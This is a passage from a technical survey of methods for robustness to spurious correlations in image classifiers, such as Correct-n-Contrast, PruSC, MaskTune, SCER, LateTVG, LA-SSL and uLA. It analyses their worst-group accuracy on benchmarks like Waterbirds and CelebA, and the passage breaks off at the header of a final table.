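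GEORGE and ExMap assume that clusters follow the spurious attribute. If the clusters follow the core feature instead, balancing the classes within them can remove the link between that feature and the class. For example, if a method clusters both classes together, as ExMap does, one cluster might contain 1,000 ducks, ten of them mislabelled "landbird". Giving both classes equal weight within this cluster makes the duck's body useless for predicting the class, and the background becomes the best remaining cue.

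XRM looks for labels that conflict with a confident prediction, so mislabelled images can mislead it as they do Just Train Twice. GIC relies on differences between two datasets. If annotators counted dark blond hair as blond in the second dataset but not in the first, the link between hair colour and class would change while the link between gender and class might stay the same. GIC could then treat hair colour as the spurious attribute.

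One response is to use a few group labels. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, infer soft groups for most of the training data, but guide the inference with a small set of group-labelled examples and group-labelled validation images.

Another option is to ask a person which feature the class is supposed to depend on. People usually know that "waterbird" refers to the bird, even if they haven't thought of the background as a problem, and inferred environments can help them notice it. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs without group labels, the planes it classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly in green landscapes. Paranjape and colleagues showed people four examples from one of AGRO's groups and asked which of two further examples belonged with them. They were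 right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples in many of the groups therefore share something people can recognize, but a person would still have to decide whether it is spurious.

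## Making the encoder ignore the spurious attribute

Reweighting changes how much each image counts in training, but it sets no target for the features that the encoder computes. After upweighting, a network may still place forest birds and lake birds far apart in feature space, as long as its last layer makes little use of the difference. Other methods aim for *alignment*, which means that images of the same class have similar features whatever their spurious attribute. For example, an image of a duck in a forest should have features close to those of an image of a duck on a lake.

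Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-n-Contrast*, measure misalignment as an average distance. For two groups g and g′ with the same class but different attributes, and an encoder Φ, the alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(g,g')=\frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in g'}\big\|\Phi(x_i)-\Phi(x_j)\big\|$$

They also prove that this distance limits how far the worst group can fall behind. Let B be an upper limit on the norm of the last layer's weights, and C₁ the most that the loss can change per unit change in the class scores. Two images whose features are a distance d apart then differ in loss by at most BC₁d, so groups with similar features must have similar losses. For each class y, with probability at least 1 − δ,

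$$L_{\text{worst}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\; B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}(y)\;+\;\max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

where L_align(y) is the largest alignment loss between two groups of the class, |G_y| is the number of those groups and C₂ is the highest possible loss. The last term allows for the difference between training images and new ones. With δ = 0.05 it is 0.15 C₂ for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA but 0.73 C₂ for the 56 waterbirds on land, so on Waterbirds the guarantee is weak even with perfect alignment. It also limits only the gap between groups. An encoder that gives every image the same features is perfectly aligned and useless, so a method must keep the classes apart as well.

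### Correct-n-Contrast

Computing the alignment loss requires group labels. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) replaces them with the output of a reference model:

1. Train a reference model with ERM, using early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, and record its prediction for every training image. Splitting its features into as many clusters as there are classes, and using the cluster as the prediction, worked better than using the predicted class.
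2. Pick a training image as the *anchor*. Draw *positives*, which have the anchor's class but a different prediction, and *negatives*, which have another class but the anchor's prediction.
3. Train a new network to place the anchor closer to the positives than to the negatives, and to predict the class at the same time.

If the anchor is a waterbird on water, most positives should be waterbirds on land and most negatives should be landbirds on water. The anchor then shares its bird type with the positives and its background with the negatives, so the background doesn't help tell them apart.

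With all feature vectors scaled to length one, the contrastive loss for an anchor z, positives z⁺ and negatives z⁻ is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_m^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z\cdot z_k^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. For example, take one positive, one negative and τ = 0.5. If the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, the loss is 1.46. If training reverses the two similarities, it drops to 0.26. The full objective is λL_con + (1 − λ)L_cross, where L_cross is the ordinary cross-entropy.

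CnC reached a WGA of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice reached 83.8% and 81.5%, and Group DRO reached 89.9% and 88.9%. CnC used group labels on the validation images to choose both the reference model and the final network.

The choice of which images to pair matters a great deal. In Waterbirds, two random images of the same class share a background 90.5% of the time, and two random images of different classes have different backgrounds just as often. Contrasting images by class alone therefore mostly trains the network to separate backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues tested class-only pairing and two partial versions of their own rule. The table also includes a result from an appendix to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) for a network trained to minimize the alignment loss directly. "Attribute information" is the estimated mutual information between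 the features and the background or gender.

| Training rule | Waterbirds: WGA | Alignment loss | Attribute information | CelebA: WGA | Alignment loss | Attribute information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by class alone | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.484 | 61.5% | 0.383 | 0.322 |
| Negatives from another class, any prediction | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.160 | 79.2% | 0.345 | 0.238 |
| Negatives with the same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.016 | 75.0% | 0.337 | 0.213 |
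| CnC | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.002 | 88.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Alignment loss minimized directly | 82.3% | 0.216 | 0.327 | 82.3% | 0.259 | 0.159 |

(For the last row, the appendix prints average accuracies below the worst-group accuracies, which is impossible. The table assumes that the two columns were swapped, which also fits the accompanying text.)

Among the contrastive rules, the one with the best alignment has the highest WGA and the one with the worst alignment has the lowest, but the order in between is less regular. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency on coloured digits, where a stronger correlation between digit and colour raised ERM's alignment loss and lowered its WGA. Better alignment alone is not enough, however. Minimizing the distance directly (last row) gave much better alignment but lowered WGA by about six points on both datasets and made the features less informative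 about the class. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the absence of negatives, which would otherwise push the classes apart.

CnC still depends on the reference model, whose predictions matched the spurious attribute for 94.7% of the images in Waterbirds (background) and 84.0% in CelebA (gender). If these figures refer to the training images, the Waterbirds figure is weak evidence that the model learned the background, because even a perfect bird classifier would match the background 95.0% of the time. A perfect hair-color classifier would match gender for only 55.1% of the CelebA images, so the predictions there must have followed gender.

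To test how much errors in these predictions matter, Zhang and colleagues took the true colour labels of the coloured digits and replaced a fraction at random. With 10% replaced, WGA fell from 80.6% to 61.3% for CnC and from 78.4% to 53.8% for Just Train Twice. Only about 0.5% of the digits are minority examples, so this creates roughly 16 false minority examples for each real one. Contrastive training reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Given the true attributes on Waterbirds and CelebA, CnC scored within 0.3 points of Group DRO, so its advantage comes mainly from making better use of imperfect predictions.

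### Pruning a trained network

CnC trains a second network from the start. PruSC, the method of Le and colleagues, instead looks for a part of the existing ERM network that relies less on the spurious attribute:

1. Cluster the ERM features of all training images with k-means, using eight clusters.
2. Build a class-balanced subset with about a tenth of the training data. It includes every image that lies in a cluster where another class makes up at least 90% of the images. The rest come in equal numbers from the other clusters.
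3. Freeze the network's weights and learn a score π_i for each weight, which determines whether to keep it.
4. Remove the weights with low scores, about half of the total, and fine-tune the remaining ones on the subset for a few epochs.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L=L_{\text{cross}}+\alpha\sum_i\pi_i+\beta L_{\text{con}}$$

The middle term encourages removing weights. In the contrastive term, positives are examples from the anchor's class but a different cluster, and negatives are examples from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class. PruSC therefore pushes apart the representations of even two blond women if they share a cluster. This is meant to break up the clusters, which are assumed to follow spurious attributes.

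Le and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on CelebA, starting from an ERM network with a WGA of about 50%:

| Pruning | Fine-tuning on the subset | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| With the contrastive loss | Yes | 89.6% |
| With the contrastive loss | No | 43.7% |
| Without the contrastive loss | Yes | 41.8% |
| None | Whole network | 78.9% |
| None | Last layer only | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning on the subset accounts for about three quarters of the gain over ERM, and pruning with the contrastive loss adds the remaining ten points. Ordinary pruning gave worse results than no pruning. It may have removed weights that encoded the core feature and that a few epochs of fine-tuning could not restore, since the spurious feature was enough to classify most of the images.

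In the main comparison, with a larger network, PruSC reached 89.7% on CelebA and 82.5% on Waterbirds, without group labels in training or validation. The CelebA result is not directly comparable with those from the standard training set. The group sizes that Le and colleagues list add up to 74,560 training images, less than half the usual number, and only 1,558 of them are non-blond women, who are normally the largest group. 97% of the non-blond people are therefore men, so both hair-color classes are strongly correlated with gender, as both bird types are with background in Waterbirds. This probably makes ERM rely more on gender.

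Because PruSC doesn't target a named attribute, Le and colleagues also checked the hair classifier on groups defined by beard, makeup, lipstick, age and pale skin. Accuracy on the smallest training group was at least 89% for each attribute. But a method can improve accuracy on the rarest group and still make another group the worst. When they divided people by age, WGA fell from 88.2% with ERM to 82.0% with PruSC, because the pruned network made more mistakes on older people who were not blond.

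Unlike reweighting, alignment can help with a group that has no training images. In one dataset of skin lesions, almost half of the benign lesions were photographed with coloured patches on the skin, and none of the malignant ones were. Le and colleagues added patches to malignant test images and found a WGA of 34.4% for ERM and 75.1% for PruSC. Reweighting has no malignant images with patches to upweight, but PruSC can bring benign images with and without patches closer together, which can teach the network to ignore patches on malignant lesions too.

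### Hiding what the network looked at

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, change the images instead of setting a target for the features:

1. Train a network fully with ERM.
2. Compute a heatmap A of each training image for the class that the network predicts.
3. Black out every region whose value is more than two standard deviations σ above the heatmap's mean μ.
4. Fine-tune the network on the masked images for a single epoch with a small step size. Longer training or larger steps made it forget what it had learned before.

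The masked image is

$$\hat x=\mathbf{1}[A\le\mu+2\sigma]\odot x$$

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by one or zero. If the network classified a bird by the forest behind it, the mask hides part of the forest and the network has to find another cue. MaskTune hides the most-used region whether it is spurious or not. It therefore assumes that the remaining image contains a useful core feature, and it needs no group labels for training or selection.

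MaskTune works well when the spurious attribute is in one place. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and put a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the training images of 0–4 and 1% of those of 5–9. In the test set, only 5–9 had the square. MaskTune classified 98.3% of these images correctly, compared with 59.1% for masking a random region.

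MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA. ERM had 80.8% and 47.2%, so MaskTune gained 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 30.8 on CelebA. Its lower score on CelebA therefore does not by itself show that masking works less well on faces. For Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had also removed images that showed several birds and corrected mislabelled species. Luo and colleagues list the 86.4% beside results on the original dataset, where the task is harder. They also list 66.3% for MaskTune on MetaShift, about two points more than ERM and well within the variation between runs.

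It is still doubtful that one mask can hide gender. At most a fifth of the values in any heatmap can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so most of the face stays visible. The jaw, eyebrows, beard and hair length all indicate gender, and hiding one leaves the others. The mask may also cover the hair, which is the core feature.

In an experiment with two coloured patches on each digit, accuracy on the misleading test images was only 24.7% after one round of masking, compared with 18.6% for ERM. A second round raised it to 97.0% when the first mask stayed in place, but only to 30.7% when the round started again from the unmasked images. A cue that appears in several places may therefore need several masks, but the benchmark results come from a single round. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also expect the method to fail when a camera slightly changes the colour of every pixel,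 because such a cue has no location to mask.

MaskTune's large gain on CelebA may come from relying less on gender, since its heatmaps suggest that it focuses more on hair than ERM does. But the gain could also come from predicting "blond" more often, which would help blond men even if gender still influenced the predictions. The drop in average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3% is consistent with this second explanation. Accuracies for all four groups would help to separate the two.

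### Regularizing features with known groups

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, return to setting a target for the features, but with group labels. Their method, SCER, computes the mean feature vector of every group. The difference between backgrounds within a class, averaged over the classes, gives a spurious direction Δ_spur. The difference between classes on the same background, averaged over the backgrounds, gives a core direction Δ_core. Under simplifying assumptions, the worst-group error of a linear classifier with weights β is typically

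$$E_{\text{worst}}=F\!\left(\tfrac12\,\rho(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|-\tfrac12\,\rho(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|\right)$$

Here F is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ measures how closely the classifier's weights follow a direction, and the norms account for how much the features vary. If the spurious product is 1 and the core product is 3, the error is F(−1), or 15.9%. Without the spurious product, the error falls to 6.7%. SCER adds the spurious product to its training loss and subtracts the core product.

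SCER reached a WGA of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. It needs the class and spurious attribute of every training image, both to compute the group means and to compute the worst-group loss, which it minimizes alongside the new terms. Group DRO needs the same labels, so SCER's results should be compared with those of methods that use group labels. Most of the improvement also comes from the worst-group loss. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation, WGA was 10.1% with ERM, 70.7% with the worst-group loss alone and 72.8% with both new terms added.

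The new terms helped more when one group was missing from the training data, with a WGA of 59.6% compared with 44.1% for Group DRO. As with the skin lesions, a target for the features can help even for a group that has no training examples to reweight.

Park and colleagues also replaced the group labels with environments inferred by EIIL. They tested this version only on coloured digits, where the inferred environments matched the true groups for over 95% of the images. Average test accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for Group DRO with the same environments, but the results varied by more than five points between runs. It is unclear how SCER would perform with the less accurate groups that such methods find in photographs.

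### Do the features have to be free of the attribute?

The spurious product in SCER's formula is zero either when the group means coincide, so that the features no longer separate the backgrounds, or when the classifier ignores the direction in which the means differ. The formula gives the same error in both cases.

A feature that contains the spurious attribute can help a classifier remove that attribute from other features. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If an encoder has the two features b + 2a and a, a classifier can subtract twice the second from the first and recover b exactly. Deleting the second feature would leave only b + 2a, which always has the same sign as a.

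Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested whether removing the background helps on Waterbirds. They froze encoders pretrained on other images and fitted only a linear classifier. To find features that describe the background, they used outlines of the birds and measured how strongly each neuron depended on pixels inside and outside the outline. They also trained a linear *autoencoder*, which splits the features into a part that predicts the class, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, and then reconstructs the original from all three. It needs group labels, both to learn the background part and to balance the groups. For a ResNet-50 encoder, the results were:

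| Input to the classifier | Extra information | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| All features | None | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | Bird outlines | 67.7% |
| Class part of the autoencoder | Group labels | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of the class part | Group labels | 81.7% |
| All features, classifier fitted on balanced backgrounds | Balanced images | 82.9% |

Removing background features helped, but keeping them all and fitting the classifier on balanced images worked at least as well. The two best results are too close to rank because the last one varied by about four points between runs. The balanced images also came from the test set and included about 500 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. Still, the experiment shows that a linear classifier could do well on this encoder's features even though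 they contained background information.

Selecting neurons was also unreliable. It lowered WGA with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, probably because individual neurons mixed information about the bird and the background, as in the example above.

Trying to remove the attribute altogether can lower WGA. In the Waterbirds training data, the type of bird predicts the background 95% of the time, so features that contain no information about the background can contain little about the bird. *Correct-N-Contrast* tests *domain-adversarial training*, in which the encoder is trained to prevent a second network from recognizing the attribute. With the attribute inferred from an ERM model's predictions, WGA was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. Alignment avoids this conflict because it compares images only within a class.

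Alignment also helps when balanced data are not available. In another test on Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with the contrastive loss alone, froze it and then fitted the last layer with ordinary cross-entropy. WGA was 84.0%, although the training data were still skewed. When they let the encoder change during this last step, the network began to rely on the background again, and the gap between worst-group and average error became similar to ERM's.

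## Self-supervised encoders trained without any labels

An encoder trained to predict the class learns the background because the background helps predict the label. Self-supervised training removes that reason, but the encoder can still favour the background because it learns whatever makes its own task easiest. If its features describe the bird as well as the forest, a last layer could then pick out the bird.

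### Learning from two views of an image

The most common procedures make two *views* of each image by cropping, flipping and otherwise altering it at random. The encoder learns to give both views similar feature vectors. It could do this by giving every image the same vector, so each procedure needs a way to prevent that.

SimCLR does so by comparing each view with other images. If z and z′ are the vectors of the two views, scaled to length one, and z_k are the vectors of other images, its loss is

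$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z'/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z'/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

In SimCLR's contrastive loss, the only positive for one view of an image is the other view of the same image. Correct-n-Contrast has a similar loss but chooses its pairs using class labels and a reference model. SimSiam uses a small extra network to predict one view's vector from the other's, without comparing the image to other images. Each training step treats the vector being predicted as fixed.

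If one crop of a photograph shows a duck's head and some reeds, and another shows only water and reeds, the encoder can match the two crops by their surroundings but not by the duck. Random crops often leave out part of a bird, but nearly all include some background.

Whether the background is spurious depends on whether someone later uses the encoder to classify birds or landscapes. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang et al., 2024) therefore defines a spurious feature as one that correlates strongly with the core feature in most training images but is of no use for the later task. Removing the background before that task is known would be a mistake. A better aim is to represent the bird clearly enough for a last layer to detect it.

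### Connectivity between groups

Hamidieh and colleagues describe the effect of the random alterations by how easily they make images from different groups look alike. The *connectivity* of two groups is the average probability that a pair of views, one typical of each group, comes from the same original image. There are three kinds:

- **Spurious connectivity** links groups with the same attribute but different classes, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on water.
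- **Invariant connectivity** links groups with the same class but different attributes, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- **Opposite connectivity** links groups that differ in both.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for photographs. As a proxy, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to tell two groups apart and measured its error on altered images. The error is higher when the alterations more often make one group look like the other.

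| Dataset | Spurious | Invariant | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |

Spurious connectivity is the highest on all four datasets. After cropping and other alterations, waterbirds and landbirds on the same background are harder to tell apart than water and land behind the same type of bird. The alterations may not cause all of this difficulty, since the bird types may also be harder to distinguish in the original photographs.

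A small model shows what this does to the features. Take four groups of equal size, in the order waterbirds on water, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. Let a be the spurious connectivity, b the invariant, g the opposite and r the connectivity within a group. (Hamidieh and colleagues switch the meaning of their symbols between definitions, so the letters here are different.) The connectivities form the matrix

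$$M=\begin{pmatrix} r&a&b&g\\ a&r&g&b\\ b&g&r&a\\ g&b&a&r\end{pmatrix}$$

For a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, the best features F are those for which FFᵀ is as close as possible to M. They consist of the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are:

| Direction | Values for the four groups | Eigenvalue |
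|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | r + a + b + g |
| Attribute | 1, 1, −1, −1 | r + a − b − g |
| Class | 1, −1, 1, −1 | r + b − a − g |
| Match between the two | 1, −1, −1, 1 | r + g − a − b |

The attribute's eigenvalue exceeds the class's by 2(a − b), so the attribute dominates whenever spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity. As a rough illustration, we can use the measured errors and set r to 50, the error of a classifier trying to distinguish a group from itself. On Waterbirds, this gives eigenvalues of 56.3 for the attribute and 28.1 for the class, so the features would separate backgrounds about 1.4 times as widely as bird types. On CelebA, the eigenvalues are 53.9 and 40.5, and the ratio of the distances is about 1.15.

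Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier on these features will follow the attribute, but this depends on which groups have labelled examples. If all four groups do, the class direction alone separates the two classes perfectly, and the boundary with the widest margin ignores the attribute. Now suppose the labelled data contain only the two majority groups. Let s be the size of the attribute feature and c the size of the class feature. The two groups lie at (s, c) and (−s, −c), and the widest-margin classifier weights the features in the proportion s to c. Its score for a waterbird on land, at (−s, c), is proportional to c² − s², so it misclassifies the bird when s is greater than c. The encoder can also lose the class feature if it has room for only a few directions, since it keeps those with the largest eigenvalues first.

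### Balancing the groups before training

The groups in this model are already equal in size, so balancing them would not remove the preference for the attribute. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on real images by resampling the data with the true group labels before training SimSiam. They either matched the group proportions of the validation set, cut every group to the size of the smallest, or repeated images from the smaller groups. The changes in WGA, in percentage points, were:

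| Dataset | Matched to validation set | Larger groups cut | Smaller groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +3.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| CelebA | −1.7 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| MetaShift | −3.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Coloured digits | −8.7 | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | −8.3 | −14.4 | −19.4 |

None of the three strategies helped on every dataset, and all three did considerable harm on the last two. Cutting groups discards images, and repeating images adds no variety, which may explain part of the harm. Group labels are therefore less useful for sampling here than in supervised training.

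### A pruned encoder for the second view

LateTVG, the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, leaves the image alterations alone and changes the encoder that processes one of the views:

1. Make two views of an image in the usual way.
2. Pass the first through the encoder.
3. Pass the second through a copy in which a large share of the weights in the last few layers, those closest to zero, are set to zero.
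4. Train the encoder to make the two vectors similar, and renew the pruned copy as training proceeds.

Features that depend on the pruned weights are missing from the second vector, so the encoder has to rely on other features to match the two vectors. Hamidieh and colleagues expect this to favour more difficult features. They also suggest that pruning affects minority examples most, as earlier work on supervised networks found, which would raise the loss on these examples and give them more influence. LateTVG trains the encoder without class or group labels.

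The evaluation does need them. Hamidieh and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on group-balanced data, which they made by discarding images from the larger groups. For Waterbirds, with 56 images in its smallest training group, this leaves 224. Their encoders also started from random weights, so everything they knew about images came from the benchmark's own training set. The last column shows a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with the same kind of classifier:

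| WGA | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, mean of five best settings | SimSiam trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% | 79.3% |
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 69.5% |
| Coloured digits | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 86.4% |

The best-setting figures are probably too favourable. Hamidieh and colleagues list an average accuracy of 54.8% beside a WGA of 56.3% for Waterbirds, and 70.1% beside 79.6% for MetaShift. A model's average accuracy cannot be lower than its WGA, so each pair must combine different models. Averaged over the five best settings, LateTVG gains 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.3 on CelebA, but loses 3.5 on the coloured digits.

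On Waterbirds, plain SimSiam had an average accuracy of only 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Its features barely distinguished the two bird types, which is a more basic problem than a preference for the background. A supervised encoder trained from random weights did no better on the worst group, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Pretraining on more images helped far more than LateTVG did, although the ImageNet encoder was also a larger network.

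Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their connectivity measurements on the learned features. On CelebA, LateTVG reduced spurious connectivity from 18.9% to 15.8% and raised invariant connectivity from 15.7% to 17.9%, making invariant connectivity the higher of the two. On Waterbirds, invariant connectivity rose from 9.4% to 13.5%, but spurious connectivity hardly changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%, which is consistent with the low accuracy that remained on that dataset.

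### Sampling images that the encoder learns slowly

Just Train Twice uses a network's classification mistakes to look for minority examples. A self-supervised encoder trained without labels makes no such mistakes, but it still learns some images faster than others. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures an image's *learning speed* by how similar the encoder's vectors for its two views are during training. On corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object usually comes with its own kind of image noise, this similarity rose faster for images with the usual noise than for the exceptions.

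Their method, LA-SSL, draws the slowly learned images more often. It keeps a running average s_i of the similarity for each image i and, after a warm-up period, samples the image with a probability proportional to

$$h(s_i)=\max\big(0,\ s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\big)$$

Here s* is a low percentile of all the averages, and γ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. With s* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an image with an average of 0.5 has a weight of 0.8, and one with 0.8 has a weight of 0.2. An image with an average above 0.9 has a weight of zero, so the encoder doesn't train on it again unless the threshold rises.

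Zhu and colleagues fitted the linear classifier on the same skewed data as the encoder. This is a harder test than the balanced classifier of Hamidieh and colleagues, and it needs no group labels. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, with noise unrelated to the object in the test set, was:

| Training images with the usual noise | SimCLR | LA-SSL | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
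| 98% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 33.4% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| 99.5% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 24.7% |

LA-SSL improved on SimCLR at every correlation level, but by less as the correlation grew stronger. The choice of self-supervised procedure mattered at least as much as using LA-SSL. DINO, which trains one network to match the output of another, reached 52.8% at the 95% level with ordinary sampling and 54.7% with LA-SSL. SimSiam reached only 21.2% and 24.0%.

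On CelebA, LA-SSL raised accuracy on blond men (reported as recall) from 37.2% to 38.9%, so its WGA was at most 38.9%. Hamidieh and colleagues reached 76.7% with an ordinary SimCLR encoder trained on CelebA and a balanced classifier. Evidently the encoder retains much of the information about hair colour, but a classifier fitted on skewed data doesn't use it well. Zhu and colleagues left out Waterbirds because it has too few images for self-supervised training.

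Another test used a set of chest X-rays with most of the healthy men removed, so that both age and sex correlated with the diagnosis. LA-SSL raised precision from 56.0% to 59.5% for men and from 32.7% to 34.7% for the oldest patients. It could help with both attributes because it doesn't target either one.

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect through feature variance. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the features vary most, and the spurious attribute often lies along these directions. The variance was more concentrated in a few directions when the correlation in the training data was stronger. LA-SSL spread it more evenly. This resembles the four-group model, in which the attribute's larger eigenvalue also means larger variance.

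One can also even out the variance after training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, examine the usual penalty on large weights. If λ_j is the variance of the features along direction j, and v_j is the classifier's weight once that direction has been rescaled to a variance of one, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

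Relying on a direction with ten times the variance therefore incurs a tenth of the penalty. *Whitening* rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance and the same penalty. It raised WGA on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without group labels. The encoder in this test was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with class labels, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how well whitening works on self-supervised features. Whitening also relies on the high-variance directions being the spurious ones. On a text benchmark where the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words, it made no significant difference.

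### A self-supervised encoder as the reference model

If self-supervised features favour the spurious attribute, they can also be used to detect it. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) checked this by fitting linear classifiers on frozen self-supervised encoders. On CelebA, accuracy for hair colour fell from 94.0% on data with the original correlation to 75.4% when all groups counted equally, while accuracy for gender fell only from 95.7% to 90.6%. On coloured digits, accuracy for the digit fell from 98.9% to 27.0%, and accuracy for the colour from 99.9% to 96.0%.

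Their method, uLA, uses this in four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the images alone, with a contrastive method similar to SimCLR.
2. Freeze it and fit a linear classifier for the class on the skewed data. Its prediction ŷ_bias serves as a guess at the spurious attribute, so a predicted "waterbird" stands for a water background.
3. From the training data, estimate p̂(y | ŷ_bias), the probability of each true class y given that prediction.
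4. Add a new last layer to a copy of the encoder and train both, with the adjusted probabilities below. Drop the adjustment when classifying new images.

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid\hat y_{\text{bias}})\big)$$

Here h_θ(x)_y is the new network's score for class y, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The added term already accounts for what the background reveals about the class, so the network gains little from learning it too.

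For example, suppose the first classifier identifies every background in Waterbirds correctly. Of the 3,554 training images on land, 56 show waterbirds. With η = 1 and a new network whose scores are all zero, the adjusted probability of the correct class is 1.6% for a waterbird on land and 98.4% for a landbird on land. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score is proportional to one minus this probability, so each waterbird on land has about 62 times the influence of each landbird on land. There are about 62 times as many landbirds on land, so the two groups start with the same total influence. The adjustment initially balances the classes on each background without repeating any image.

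A linear classifier on a frozen encoder also has much less capacity to memorize the minority examples than the full network that Just Train Twice has to stop training early.

uLA reached a WGA of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with no group labels in training and a selection rule that also used the first classifier's predictions in their place. The Waterbirds result says little about self-supervised training, however. For that dataset, Tsirigotis and colleagues took a ready-made ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet from PyTorch's model collection, whose standard weights come from training with class labels. On CelebA, where they did train the encoder without labels, WGA varied by 3.7 points between runs.

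### Combinations missing from the training data

Tsirigotis and colleagues also built a test in which some groups have no training images to reweight. It uses MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The objects have six shapes and six colours, and the task is to recognize the shape. In training, each shape appears in only two to five of the colours, although every colour appears with some shape. The test set contains all 36 combinations equally often. The validation set lacks the same combinations as the training set, so group labels give no method an advantage in choosing settings.

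| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

These accuracies are averages over all combinations. For every method except uLA, accuracy is close to the share of combinations seen, as it would be for a network that recognized the familiar combinations and almost none of the new ones. Even if uLA classified every familiar combination correctly, its accuracy on the new ones must be at least 39% with two colours per shape and 88% with five.

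Tsirigotis and colleagues credit this gain mainly to the self-supervised pretraining, which used only the images with familiar combinations, rather than to the logit adjustment. Telling individual photographs apart may require an encoder to represent shape and colour separately, whereas a network trained on class labels can learn each familiar combination as a whole. On CelebA, however, pretraining brought little improvement when followed by ordinary training and a larger one when combined with logit adjustment.

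### Large pretrained encoders

Recent encoders have trained on far more images than these benchmarks contain. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, tested DINOv2, a family of self-supervised vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them. They froze each encoder and fitted an ordinary linear classifier on the skewed Waterbirds training set, without group labels. For comparison, they also used deep feature reweighting, which needs group labels:

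| Parameters in the encoder | WGA, ordinary classifier | WGA, deep feature reweighting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
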